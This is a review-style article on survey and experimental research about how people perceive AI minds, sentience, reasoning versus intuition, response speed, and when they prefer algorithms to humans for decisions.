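People are less certain about AI sentience when asked about it directly than their almost unanimous ratings of pain and pleasure suggest. In November and December 2024, the Sentience Institute asked 1,099 US adults whether any sentient robots or AIs already exist, as part of its repeated Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. Asked whether sentient AI is possible at all, 35% said yes and 25% said no.

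The question covers all AI, and fewer people believe that a particular system is sentient. Ladak and colleagues report that in an earlier AIMS survey, about 20% of respondents thought some existing AI was sentient, but only 10% thought ChatGPT was.

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in similar venues. In May 2024, they asked both groups how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience, defined as having a point of view of one's own from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among researchers. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group gave large probabilities.

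In a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, 67% of 300 people in the United States attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Participants rated ChatGPT on a scale from 1, "clearly not an experiencer", to 100, "clearly an experiencer", and the 67% are those who chose anything above 1. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels something could well be among them. The result shows that most participants hesitated to rule consciousness out, not that most believed ChatGPT is conscious.

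So the most common view is still that AI is intelligent, though not necessarily more intelligent than people, and probably unfeeling. But in the AIMS survey, people who said AI has feelings or were unsure outnumbered those who said it doesn't.

The public and the researchers disagreed more about which tasks require feeling. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work at a human level as a therapist, as a judge or as the author of a complex book. Among researchers, this view fell short of a majority for every task on the list. Many people, then, think a lack of feeling limits what a machine can do. Dreyfus made a similar claim about intuition, which he considered necessary for intelligence in everyday life.

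None of these surveys asked about intuition or instinct. Separate experiments have tested whether people think AI decides by reason.

### Do people think AI is smarter than they are?

People can credit AI with intelligence without thinking it superior to humans. Stone's participants did not rate ChatGPT above adults for thinking, and the 200 people who checked Santoro and Monin's list of attributes rated humans above AI even at computation. These are overall ratings, and people may have been thinking of common sense, or of knowing which numbers to multiply. They would surely still agree that a computer multiplies large numbers faster than they can.

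Views about the future are harder to interpret. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 64% thought AI would likely be able to do any intellectual task a human can, but 61% thought it would never surpass human intelligence. If the same people answered both questions, at least 25% of them must have given both answers.

Those answers are compatible. Someone might expect AI to catch up with people but not surpass them, perhaps because it learns from what people have written. Other respondents may think intelligence includes more than performance on intellectual tasks. For example, a person who thinks a good judge or therapist needs feelings could expect AI to pass every exam and still fall short of human intelligence as a whole.

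Another possible explanation is that some respondents agree with whatever statement they are shown. Pollsters could test this by asking people who gave both answers to name something a very capable AI would still do worse than a person. Those with a real view about the limits of machines should be able to answer.

Differences in wording certainly explain part of the conflict between the surveys. In 2023 the Sentience Institute repeated a YouGov question about how likely AI is to become more intelligent than people, and concluded that people expect it to. Its "likely" group combined those who answered "somewhat likely", those who answered "very likely" and those who said AI already is more intelligent. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is somewhat likely in the long run might still agree with a differently worded statement that machines will never really surpass us. People may also have become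 more sceptical between 2023 and 2025, even though AI was improving quickly. The "AI effect" is one possible reason, since people who read about advances in AI put more weight on the traits they think machines lack.

### Who sees more of a mind in AI?

Reading a chatbot's answers makes people credit it with more of a mind, at least briefly. In an experiment released in March 2023, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone showed people three brief prompts with ChatGPT's replies. Participants credited ChatGPT with more agency than experience, and Ladak and colleagues report that ratings of both rose after participants saw the replies. The size of the increase depended on how readily a person anthropomorphises things in general.

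*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) reports that after reading a language model's replies, participants rated their own agency and experience higher than before, but considered both less unique to humans. This can fit with the AI effect because Santoro and Monin asked which traits are *essential* to being human, and a trait can be essential without being unique, as breathing is. However, both exposure experiments compare answers before and after reading, and people can change an answer simply because they have had longer to think about it. A comparison group that read replies written by a person would help to separate the effect of extra thinking time from the effect of the AI's replies.

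What a chatbot writes also affects how conscious it seems. *AI models as consciousness attributors* summarises an earlier survey in which a language model's self-reflection and emotional expression made it seem conscious more than its apparent knowledge did. The same cue could make the model seem more conscious to one person and less conscious to another. On this evidence, a chatbot that knows a lot about tax law would seem clever without seeming to feel much, while one that talks about its doubts and moods might seem to feel more. Some readers, though, would be suspicious of the talk of moods.

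*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* notes that, outside experiments, people who know AI systems better also tend to credit language models with more consciousness. Using chatbots might lead people to this belief, or people who already see a mind in chatbots might enjoy using them more. The exposure experiments make the first explanation more plausible but don't rule out the second.

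Alongside the nationally representative AIMS survey of late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 Americans on Prolific. Far more of the Prolific group had held a conversation with a robot or an AI (64%, compared with 29% of the AIMS sample). Yet fewer of them thought that sentient AI already exists (11% against 17%), and more denied it (64% against 45%). They also averaged lower on mind perception (40.6 out of 100 against 45.6), which measures how far people think AI can think analytically, be rational, experience emotions and have feelings.

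Heavier use does not explain that gap. Within both samples, people with more exposure to AI in stories, news and other media perceived more mind in it, as the other studies would predict. Pauketat and colleagues estimate that the difference in exposure narrowed the gap by about 1.4 points, or 27.6% of its observed size, so with equal exposure the Prolific group would have scored about 6.4 points lower instead of 5. The Prolific group was also better educated, more liberal and less religious, but the traits the researchers measured did not account for the gap. Something else about people who take many online surveys seems to make them more sceptical.

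Ladak and colleagues recruited through Prolific, so the wider public might rate AI systems somewhat higher than their participants did. Even with ratings five points higher, most of the AI systems would still be rated close to the inanimate objects for experience. But such a sample could badly mislead a researcher who wants to know what share of the public believes in sentient AI.

Children are more willing than adults to see feelings in a machine. In a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. An experimenter then ended the session by putting the robot in a closet despite its objections. Most of the children said afterwards that Robovie was intelligent and had feelings, though the 15-year-olds believed this less than the younger ones. Hidden operators controlled the robot, so it conversed better than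 an autonomous robot of the time could, and more like today's chatbots.

That result partly conflicts with Turkle's account, in which children in the early 1980s saw feeling as what separates people from computers. The children she studied had toys that played noughts and crosses, whereas Robovie talked and protested. Children may distinguish people from machines by feeling only until a machine behaves as though it has feelings.

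In a large 2025 study of American metaphors for AI, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that older adults were more likely than younger ones to describe AI in human terms. Women and people of colour also did so more often. The age difference suggests that people do not simply grow out of seeing human qualities in machines. However, describing AI as human-like does not mean believing that it feels, and a person who calls it "a helpful assistant" may mean only that it does an assistant's work.

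There is less evidence from outside the United States, but studies of how people think about minds in general suggest that people elsewhere may picture AI in partly the same way. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* cites evidence that people in diverse cultural settings distinguish bodily sensation from cognition. In only some of those settings do people treat emotion as a third category. People almost anywhere may therefore find it easy to grasp the idea of something that thinks but has no hunger or pain. How easily they grasp the idea of something that thinks but has no emotions may depend more on how their culture divides up the mind. This is a guess based on how people see minds in general. To test it, researchers would have to ask people in several countries about the same AI system, with separate questions about pain and emotion.

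### How the picture has changed since 2021

AIMS has the longest series of comparable answers. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) combines one survey from 2021 with two from 2023, covering 3,500 people in total. Respondents in 2021 perceived more mind in AI than the researchers had predicted, and respondents in 2023 perceived even more. ChatGPT's release between the two years is an obvious possible cause of the increase, but a great deal of news about AI also appeared in that time.

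Belief in AI sentience did not rise with the mind-perception score. The Sentience Institute reports that about the same share of people thought current AI was sentient in mid-2023 as in 2021, and the share in late 2024, 17%, was no higher. Both findings can be right. The score averages answers about thinking and feeling, so it rises when people credit AI with more of either, and someone can raise their rating of AI's emotions from 20 to 30 without coming to believe that any AI is sentient. Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about trends in the series.

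Cheng and colleagues asked a nationally representative US sample for metaphors for AI, collecting more than 12,000 responses over 12 months. They then used language models to score each metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. Asking for metaphors avoids suggesting ideas such as "sentience" to respondents, but the results depend on how a language model scores a short phrase. Americans generally described AI as both warm and competent. Over the year, scores for human-likeness rose by 34% and those for warmth by 41%.

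Warmth in this kind of research means seeming friendly and well-meaning. That hardly matches the cold calculator of films, but the Sentience Institute's respondents grouped friendliness with rational thought, not with feelings. The public may be coming to see AI as pleasant company while still doubting that it has subjective experience. The institute ran AIMS again in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*). Separate trends for the questions on emotions and on analytical thinking would test this interpretation better than metaphors can.

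## Do people think AI decides by reason and not intuition?

People overwhelmingly think that AI decides by reason and not by feeling. Researchers have seldom asked whether people also think it lacks intuition, so the answer is mostly unknown. The clearest evidence on reason and feeling comes from three experiments in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, a 2026 paper from University College Dublin. The researchers recruited participants online and registered their plans before collecting data.

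### How strongly people believe it

In Study 1A, 100 people rated what a decision-maker "will make decisions largely based on", from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). About half rated AI, and the rest rated a typical person. AI averaged 8.35, close to the reason end of the scale. A typical person averaged 4.33, slightly to the feeling side of the midpoint of 5, so participants apparently think of human decisions as a mixture of feeling and reason.

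A single scale from feeling to reason can't fully show that mixture, because someone who thinks people use a great deal of both has to choose the middle, as does someone who thinks they use little of either. In Study 1B, the researchers therefore asked 101 people separate questions about reason ("functionality of the options and rational arguments") and feeling ("feelings regarding the options and emotional arguments"). Each participant rated both AI and a typical person from 1 to 9 on each question. Subtracting the reason rating from the feeling rating gives an index from −8 (all reason) to +8 (all feeling). AI averaged −5.78 and a typical person +1.68, a gap of 7.46 points.

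Comparing AI with "a typical person" may widen the gap. The paper cites earlier research in which people considered their own decisions more rational than other people's, so participants might have seen a smaller difference if they had compared AI with themselves.

Readers should ignore most of the effect sizes printed in the paper. For the one-sample and paired tests, the figures labelled Cohen's *d* match the standard deviations, apparently by mistake. For AI in Study 1A, for example, the paper prints 0.855, but the distance from the midpoint in standard deviations is

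*d* = (8.35 − 5) / 0.86 ≈ 3.90.

The table does the same for the other tests, including those from Study 2, an experiment with real money. The standard deviation for the paired test can be calculated from its *t* value.

| Test | Difference | Standard deviation | Recomputed *d* | Printed *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: AI against midpoint | 3.35 | 0.86 | 3.90 | 0.855 |
| 1A: person against midpoint | −0.67 | 1.48 | −0.45 | 1.479 |
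| 1B: AI against zero | −5.78 | 2.16 | −2.68 | 2.161 |
| 1B: person against zero | 1.68 | 2.42 | 0.69 | 2.42 |
| 1B: AI against person | 7.46 | 3.34 | 2.23 | 3.345 |
| 2: AI against zero | −1.27 | 4.52 | −0.28 | 4.521 |
| 2: person against zero | 1.48 | 4.19 | 0.35 | 4.186 |

The mistake doesn't affect the averages or the significance tests, but it makes the belief about AI in Study 1A look much weaker than it was, and the belief in Study 2 look about 16 times stronger. The difference between the two groups in Study 1A is about 3.3 standard deviations, which is larger than psychologists usually see. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of AI would be closer to "reason" than a randomly chosen rating of a person about 99 times in 100.

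### Ten cents from a machine

Study 2 tested whether the belief affects what people do. It used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide some money and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In this study, the proposer offered to keep 90 cents of a dollar and give the responder 10.

A responder who cares only about money will accept 10 cents because it is more than nothing. A proposer who expects this will offer as little as possible. Real people often behave differently, and many turn down offers far below half.

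The researchers told participants that they would be randomly matched with another player and that one of the two would be the proposer, but made everyone a responder and showed everyone the same offer. Some participants believed the offer came from another person, and others believed it came from a recently developed AI. Among the 626 people in the final analysis, 49.2% of those who believed the offer came from the AI accepted it, compared with 37.5% of those who believed it came from a person. The difference of about 12 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 19 points. The effect is small by the usual standards (Cohen's *h*, a version of *d* for percentages, is about 0.24).

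Responders who faced the AI earned an average of 4.9 cents, and those who faced a person earned 3.7. At the same acceptance rates, an AI proposer would earn an average of 44 cents and a human proposer 34. Either would have earned close to 50 by offering an even split, which responders rarely refuse. The 10-cent offer is therefore rational only if the responder is also rational, and a proposer who understood people would have offered more.

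After their decision, participants rated how far the proposer had relied on reason and on feeling. The AI averaged −1.27 and the human +1.48. This gap of 2.75 points, or about 0.63 standard deviations, was much smaller than the 7.46 points in Study 1B, and almost all of the change came from ratings of the AI. Participants also disagreed about the AI much more than before, with a standard deviation of 4.52, up from 2.16.

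Several differences between the studies could explain this. In Study 1B everyone rated both AI and a person, which encourages contrast, whereas in the game each participant rated only one proposer. The labels at the ends of the scale also changed. Perhaps most importantly, Study 1B asked about AI in general, while Study 2 asked about an AI that had just made a stingy offer. Some participants may have thought the offer was greedy or stupid, regardless of who made it. Researchers who want to predict how people will treat a particular system should therefore not rely on what people say about "a typical AI".

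The Dublin researchers conclude that people decide more rationally when they face an AI because they believe the AI is rational. Their mediation analysis gives some support to this. They coded the human proposer as −1 and the AI as +1, a difference of two units, so the indirect effect of 0.1665 per unit comes to about 0.33. The total effect, also measured in the logarithm of the odds of accepting, is 0.48. By this rough calculation, the belief accounts for about 70% of the difference in acceptance, although the researchers treat it as the full explanation.

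But participants stated their beliefs after they had chosen, so someone who had just accepted 10 cents from a machine might have justified it by deciding that the offer was reasonable. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest measuring the belief several days before the game.

They also point out that people may expect less fairness from a machine. A person who keeps 90 cents knowingly breaks a norm, and the responder can punish them by giving up only 10 cents. If participants thought the AI didn't know any better, they had little reason to punish it, so more of them would accept its offer whether or not they believed it decides by reason. This seems at least as plausible as the researchers' own explanation. It also fits with half the participants still refusing the AI's offer, because people who dislike unequal outcomes would refuse it from anyone.

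Rejecting the offer isn't necessarily emotional either. A person can calmly decide that defending a principle is worth losing 10 cents. The 12-point difference therefore shows that people treat an AI's offer differently, but not that they became more rational.

The researchers suggest a good test, which is to add a human proposer described as highly intelligent or as lacking emotion. If about 49% accepted that person's offer too, the belief about reason would probably be the cause. If the figure stayed near 37%, the cause would more likely be something specific to machines.

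They also warn that the belief could have the opposite effect in games that reward cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both lose if they both do it. People who expect an AI to maximise its own payoff may expect it to betray them, and so betray it.

### Why reason and feeling are the wrong pair

None of the three Dublin studies measured beliefs about intuition. They contrasted reason with feeling, whereas psychologists contrast intuition with deliberation, which is a different distinction. A couple who spend months discussing whether a child would make them happy are deliberating, mostly about feelings. A radiologist who sees at a glance that a shadow is a tumour is using intuition and may feel nothing.

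Most people would probably say that the radiologist decides by reason, since she relies on evidence and not on how she feels about the options. They could say the same of an AI that recognises tumours instantly from millions of earlier scans. So a participant in Study 1A who thought AI had superb intuition could have chosen 9. Someone who imagined a machine working through explicit rules could also have chosen 9, so the rating doesn't distinguish between these two views.

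*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* notes that its distinction between feeling and reason may parallel the one between fast and slow thinking, but that this needs testing. Other researchers are less careful to separate the two. The Dublin questions come from Hong and Chang's work on feeling-based and reason-based choice, which Oktar and Lombrozo cite as evidence about intuitive and deliberative choice. Readers can easily conclude that an experiment on feeling has settled a question about intuition.

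Few studies ask people directly whether AI has intuition or gut feelings. One is Hesse's (2023) master's thesis, *Intuition and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which examines whether people who see AI as more intuitive are more willing to accept its advice on business strategy. Hesse noted that researchers had paid little attention to this question. In his two studies, people who saw AI as more intuitive tended to trust it more, and so did people who saw it as more rational. This is some evidence against the assumption that people regard intuition and rationality as opposites.

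The findings in Hesse's thesis are suggestive at best. Its two studies produced conflicting results on whether perceived intuition makes people accept advice, and Hesse reports that his attempt to change how intuitive AI seemed did not work and that his samples lacked diversity.

A better survey would describe each ability without using the word "intuition", which many people hear as "gut feeling". It could ask whether an AI system can tell at once that something is wrong without being able to say why, whether it works through a problem in steps, and whether it has feelings about the options. If people denied only the feelings, the popular claim that AI "has no intuition" would mainly be about feeling. If they also denied that AI can recognise a problem at once, the claim would also be about competence, which anyone can check against the AI's performance.

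### When do people value intuition?

If people do think AI lacks intuition, they may not always mind. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) report 11 studies of how people judge intuitive and deliberate reasoners, and two that put the same questions to ChatGPT. The 11 human studies had 3,066 participants in total, according to the preprint, *Folk Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

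Participants read short descriptions of imaginary people solving complex problems. One person followed their intuition and spent little time or effort, while another reflected deeply and spent a lot of both. The descriptions gave the person's past accuracy as high or low, or left it out. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how smart and how good at reasoning the person was, and how far they would follow that person's advice.

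Participants preferred the deliberate reasoner in every condition. In Study 1, the effect sizes ranged from 0.53 to 1.58 and were largest when the description didn't mention accuracy, presumably because participants assumed careful thinkers get more answers right. But they still preferred the deliberate reasoner when both reasoners had scored 95% on earlier tests, and even when both were usually wrong. Participants in France and India showed the same preference.

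The preference for deliberators was no weaker when money was at stake. In one study, participants bet on one of four people and could win a pound if that person solved a problem. The accurate deliberator drew 76.8% of the bets and the accurate intuitive thinker 21.6%. Both were described as very accurate, but without a number, so some participants may have guessed that the deliberator was slightly better. Others may have reasonably thought that careful thinking would help more with an unfamiliar problem.

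The preference for deliberation itself seems to be largely intuitive. It remained when participants had about six seconds to answer, and when they also had to memorise a pattern of crosses. In the most demanding version, with accuracy unstated, the deliberator led by 1.89 points under pressure and by 2.80 once people had time to reflect, so reflection strengthened the preference but wasn't needed to produce it. *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers*, a conference poster by Raoelison and De Neys (2026), found the preference again among 241 people.

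The ratings from ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 differed from the human averages by only 0.62 and 0.44 points. De Neys and Raoelison suggest that the models picked up the preference for deliberation over intuition from human writing. The ratings are not evidence of whether the models themselves deliberate.

All of the imaginary reasoners were human, so applying these results to AI takes some guesswork. People who also prefer deliberation in machines would count a chatbot's lack of hunches in its favour when it helps with a tax return. De Neys told Dolan (2025), in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, that it remains important to find out how quick answers and long displayed chains of reasoning affect trust in AI. He also said the preference for deliberation may lead people to undervalue the skilled intuition of experts, who often reach the right answer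 quickly.

The preference probably reverses for easy problems, since taking a minute to add 5 and 5 doesn't make someone seem wise. It may also reverse for personal questions such as "Do you love me?", where a long pause would not reassure the partner who asked.

Oktar and Lombrozo studied why people favour intuition for some personal decisions. They begin with Charles Darwin, who before his engagement listed reasons for and against marrying, including the "terrible loss of time". Many modern readers find this comical but would approve of the same method for choosing shares or a medical treatment.

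In the first experiment, 654 people recommended intuition for some kinds of decision and deliberation for others, and their recommendations predicted how they said they would choose themselves. The researchers thought intuition might appeal because it makes a choice seem more authentic, or because it signals commitment, as when someone proposes marriage without first weighing the downsides. A second experiment, with 555 people, favoured the authenticity explanation. Choosing by intuition affected how authentic and how committed a person seemed, but only the judgements of authenticity varied across kinds of decision in the same way as the recommendations. A third experiment, with 631 people, repeated these results and ruled out several other explanations.

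When Oktar and Lombrozo varied the importance of authenticity, people changed both their recommendations and how far they endorsed taking advice from human experts or algorithms. If people want a choice to reflect their true self, advice from any outsider is a poor substitute for their own intuition. This would apply even to a brilliant friend or a chatbot with perfect intuition, because neither has the intuition of the person choosing. So when people reject an AI's advice about whom to marry, their rejection is weak evidence that they think AI lacks intuition.

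### Does a slow answer seem more thoughtful?

People cannot watch anyone deliberate, so they often judge by how long an answer takes. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) tested whether they judge machines the same way. Across seven studies, 1,928 participants evaluated predictions that had arrived quickly or slowly. In several studies, they imagined having a job, such as sales officer, in which they had to consult either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast.

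In the study that examined the reasons most closely, 486 people rated the accuracy of sales predictions from 1 to 7. On average, they gave a colleague's slow predictions 4.85 and his quick ones 3.34. They gave the slow predictions of an algorithm called StatCast 4.69 and its quick ones 4.91. Slowness raised the colleague's rating by about 1.5 points and lowered the algorithm's by about 0.2, so people largely ignored the algorithm's speed.

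The researchers attribute the difference to how hard people think the task is. About 81% of participants asked about a human said predicting sales is difficult for a person, while about 79% of those asked about an algorithm said it is easy for an algorithm. Participants took a long wait as a sign of effort in both cases, but they thought effort made only a person's prediction more accurate. This explains why people don't trust an algorithm more when it is slow, but not why they trust it less. The researchers speculate that people may take the delay as a sign of a bug.

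Two smaller experiments varied the difficulty of the prediction. When participants read that a prediction was very difficult because it rested on only one or two pieces of information, they rated slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones. Difficulty matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because slowness still raised accuracy ratings more for human predictions than for algorithmic ones.

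The penalty for slow algorithms can grow with experience and affect real choices. In one study, 236 people judged 12 football predictions from an algorithm that was always quick or always slow. They rated the quick version 0.44 points higher on the first prediction and 0.78 points higher on the last. In another study, 200 people chose three of 12 predictions and earned 5 pence for each one that came true. Each prediction was shown with a response time of about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13 seconds. The times were random, so they were unrelated to accuracy, but 63.5% of the predictions people chose were quick ones.

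Other researchers have found that people trust a slow machine more. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) suggested that a delay may be useful when an algorithm helps people make important decisions, such as whether to grant parole. Efendić and colleagues also report an additional study in which people rated slow predictions as more accurate for both humans and algorithms of average expertise.

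Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes an experiment that Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov of New York University presented at a 2026 conference. They asked 240 people to do office tasks, such as drafting text or evaluating a decision, with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to answer. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many in the slower groups believed the system was "thinking". The delay did not significantly change how often people prompted the chatbot or copied its text.

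These findings may be explained by how difficult people think a task is for a machine. People think a statistical program can predict sales without effort, so a delay looks like a fault. They may think giving good advice or writing well is hard for a machine, so the same delay looks like care. Efendić and colleagues predicted this in 2020 for tasks that people consider difficult for algorithms. But people may also judge a chatbot's delays differently because they are used to reading meaning into pauses in conversation, or because some companies now advertise slower models as better at reasoning. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how quickly a chatbot and a plain statistical program each do an easy task and a hard one.

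If the chatbot result holds up, people judge whether an AI deliberates from cues such as a pause, rather than assuming that all AI does. Developers control those cues. Tan told Washington Square News (2026) that a designer could make a model appear more powerful than it is just by slowing it down. However, her participants were not under time pressure, and someone with a deadline might be less impressed by a 20-second wait.

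## Which decisions do people want kept from machines?

People who think AI lacks an ability have a reason to keep it from a decision only if they also think the decision needs that ability. The woman with the tax return doubts that a chatbot can tell when a friend is upset, but she lets it help because a tax form doesn't need that ability. She might not let it answer her friend's message. She could be wrong on either point, since the chatbot may be good at noticing distress, or the friend may only want to know the time of a train.

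She could also refuse without holding either belief, because she thinks she owes her friend a reply in her own words. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) similarly distinguishes people who avoid algorithms because they doubt the algorithms' ability from people who simply dislike choosing them. Evidence that a machine performs well should persuade the doubters, but not those who object on principle. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard describes research that found both kinds of resistance. Much of the resistance fades as AI performs better, but people consider some uses wrong however well it performs.

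### Five sources of resistance

In 2023 Julian De Freitas of Harvard and three colleagues reviewed research on why people resist AI. Haslam (2023), in *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI*, sets out the five sources of resistance that he and his co-authors identified:

- Opacity: people don't know how AI reaches its answers, so they distrust it.
- Emotionlessness: people think AI can't feel, so they expect it to do badly at tasks that seem to require emotion, such as writing music or giving dating advice.
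- Rigidity: people think AI treats every case alike and cannot learn or adapt.
- Autonomy: people fear losing control to something that acts independently of them.
- Group membership: people trust AI less because it isn't human, even when it looks human.

None of the five is intuition. Rigidity comes closest, at least if intuition is a form of recognition, as Herbert Simon argued. An expert who has seen thousands of cases notices when one is unusual, and a machine that only applied fixed rules would miss it. Emotionlessness is related to intuition only for people who think a hunch is a kind of feeling. Autonomy and group membership have little to do with intuition in either sense.

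Objecting to a machine's opacity while admiring human intuition seems inconsistent, because intuition is often just as opaque, as the neonatal nurses' warnings were at first. People may accept this from a nurse because they think they understand how her mind works. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found that people overestimate their understanding of how doctors reach a diagnosis more than their understanding of how algorithms do.

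The five sources also have different remedies. Haslam reports that a clear explanation can reduce distrust of an opaque system, and that people use a system more when its makers describe it as "machine learning" rather than an "algorithm", presumably because the phrase suggests that it adapts. Giving a machine a face, a name and a gender can make it seem less cold. But people sometimes welcome coldness. For example, those who need medication for a sexually transmitted disease would rather deal with a machine, because they expect it to judge them less.

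### Dates, diagnoses and moral decisions

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. The paper defines a task as subjective if it is open to interpretation and rests on opinion or intuition, and as objective if it depends on measurable facts. The findings come from four online lab studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000.

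Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* reports that people became more open to using algorithms for subjective tasks when researchers changed how they saw either the task or the machine. In one field study, the researchers ran two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One only offered the advice. The other added that objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date, and more people clicked on it. A click may show only curiosity, though, and is weak evidence that someone would take the advice. The researchers also made algorithms seem more human-like in emotional matters, and people then became more willing to use them for subjective tasks.

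In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann write that consumers think machines lack abilities that are "emotional or intuitive in nature", and therefore expect them to do worse at tasks that people approach with intuition or emotion. This comes close to showing that people object to a lack of intuition, but the experiments don't separate intuition from emotion. The researchers varied how emotionally human-like an algorithm seemed, and their category of subjective tasks includes matters of opinion as well as intuition. Like the Dublin experiments on reason and feeling, theirs don't show what people would think of a machine with excellent intuition and no feelings.

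Patients seem to worry less about whether a machine feels than about whether it will see them as individuals. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered about 200 business students a free stress assessment. They told some that a doctor would do it and others that a computer would, and told both groups that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of earlier cases. About 40% signed up for the doctor and about 26% for the computer. With about 100 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 25 percentage points. In another experiment, people choosing between two providers with different success rates clearly preferred the better one if both were human, but less clearly if the better one was a machine.

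The researchers call the underlying worry "uniqueness neglect", the fear that a machine will treat a patient as an average case. People who considered themselves unusual resisted medical AI more. Resistance weakened when participants were choosing for an average person, when the machine was said to tailor its care to each patient, and when a doctor made the final decision. This is again the complaint that machines are rigid. It may well involve intuition too, since a good diagnostician notices at a glance what is odd about a patient. But participants rated whether the machine would consider their unique characteristics, not whether it could spot them quickly.

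People may also be more careful with a machine's advice. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports two experiments on medical decisions in which participants took longer to evaluate advice from AI than from a person. In one of the two, they also agreed with the AI less often on difficult cases. A mathematical model of their response times suggested that they wanted more evidence before either accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. People who had already ruled out machines for medical decisions would presumably have rejected the advice quickly.

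People resist machines more stubbornly when the decisions are moral. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). Participants read about a person or a machine making a decision about driving, law, medicine or war, with someone's life or freedom at stake. They preferred that people make these decisions, even when they knew the machine's decision had turned out well.

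Bigman and Gray's mediation analyses linked this preference to the belief that machines can neither fully think nor fully feel, which doesn't fit the picture of a superb reasoner that only lacks emotion. The last studies varied the suspected causes directly. Making a machine seem more able to feel, making it seem more expert, or limiting it to giving advice made its decisions somewhat more acceptable, but none of these changes reliably removed the preference for a human.

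People's resistance to machines varies across moral decisions. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* describes two preregistered experiments in which participants acted as jurors and saw a human judge and an AI disagree. They were about as likely to defer to the AI as to the judge. In an earlier experiment by Yalcin and colleagues, however, people preferred human judges in emotionally complex divorce cases. The difference may be because people value objectivity in a criminal trial and think a machine is more objective, but other studies of criminal cases have found resistance to algorithms. The juror result may also be specific to situations where the judge and the AI disagree.

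### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite of aversion and named it "algorithm appreciation". In one of their experiments, 202 people looked at a photograph of a man and guessed his weight. They then received a second estimate, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Half were told that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

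weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

If someone first guesses 150 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 156.5, they have moved halfway toward the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. Everyone received the same number as advice, but the average weight was 0.45 for people who thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 for the others.

People also relied more on the algorithm when forecasting how popular a song would be and how attracted one person would be to another. Logg's participants were predicting a number for strangers, not getting advice about their own love lives, which may explain why the attraction result seems to contradict Castelo's finding about dating advice. If people want a romantic choice to be authentic, as Oktar and Lombrozo argue, they could accept a machine's forecast about someone else's date but ignore its advice about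 their own.

The preference for algorithms shrank when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, so they were more willing to give up a stranger's judgement than theirs. It also shrank among professional forecasters, who gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that other researchers have also found more aversion to algorithms among experts in a field.

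Seeing an algorithm make mistakes also affects how much people trust it. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They forgave a human's mistakes more readily. Logg's participants received no feedback on the quality of the advice, so they did not see any mistakes. A person who expects machines to calculate perfectly might trust one too much at first, then lose too much of that trust after one visible error.

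### What decides between aversion and appreciation

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, pooled 442 results from 163 studies to find out when people are averse to AI and when they appreciate it. The studies involved over 82,000 reactions to 93 kinds of decision, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). The team proposed that people prefer AI only if they think that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't require personal treatment.

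Coders rated each kind of decision on both points, and the researchers compared the four combinations. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives the averages with eight outliers removed. Positive values mean people preferred AI, and negative values mean they preferred humans.

| Is AI seen as more capable than people? | Is personal treatment seen as necessary? | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
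| Yes | No | 0.27 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 |
| No | No | −0.47 |

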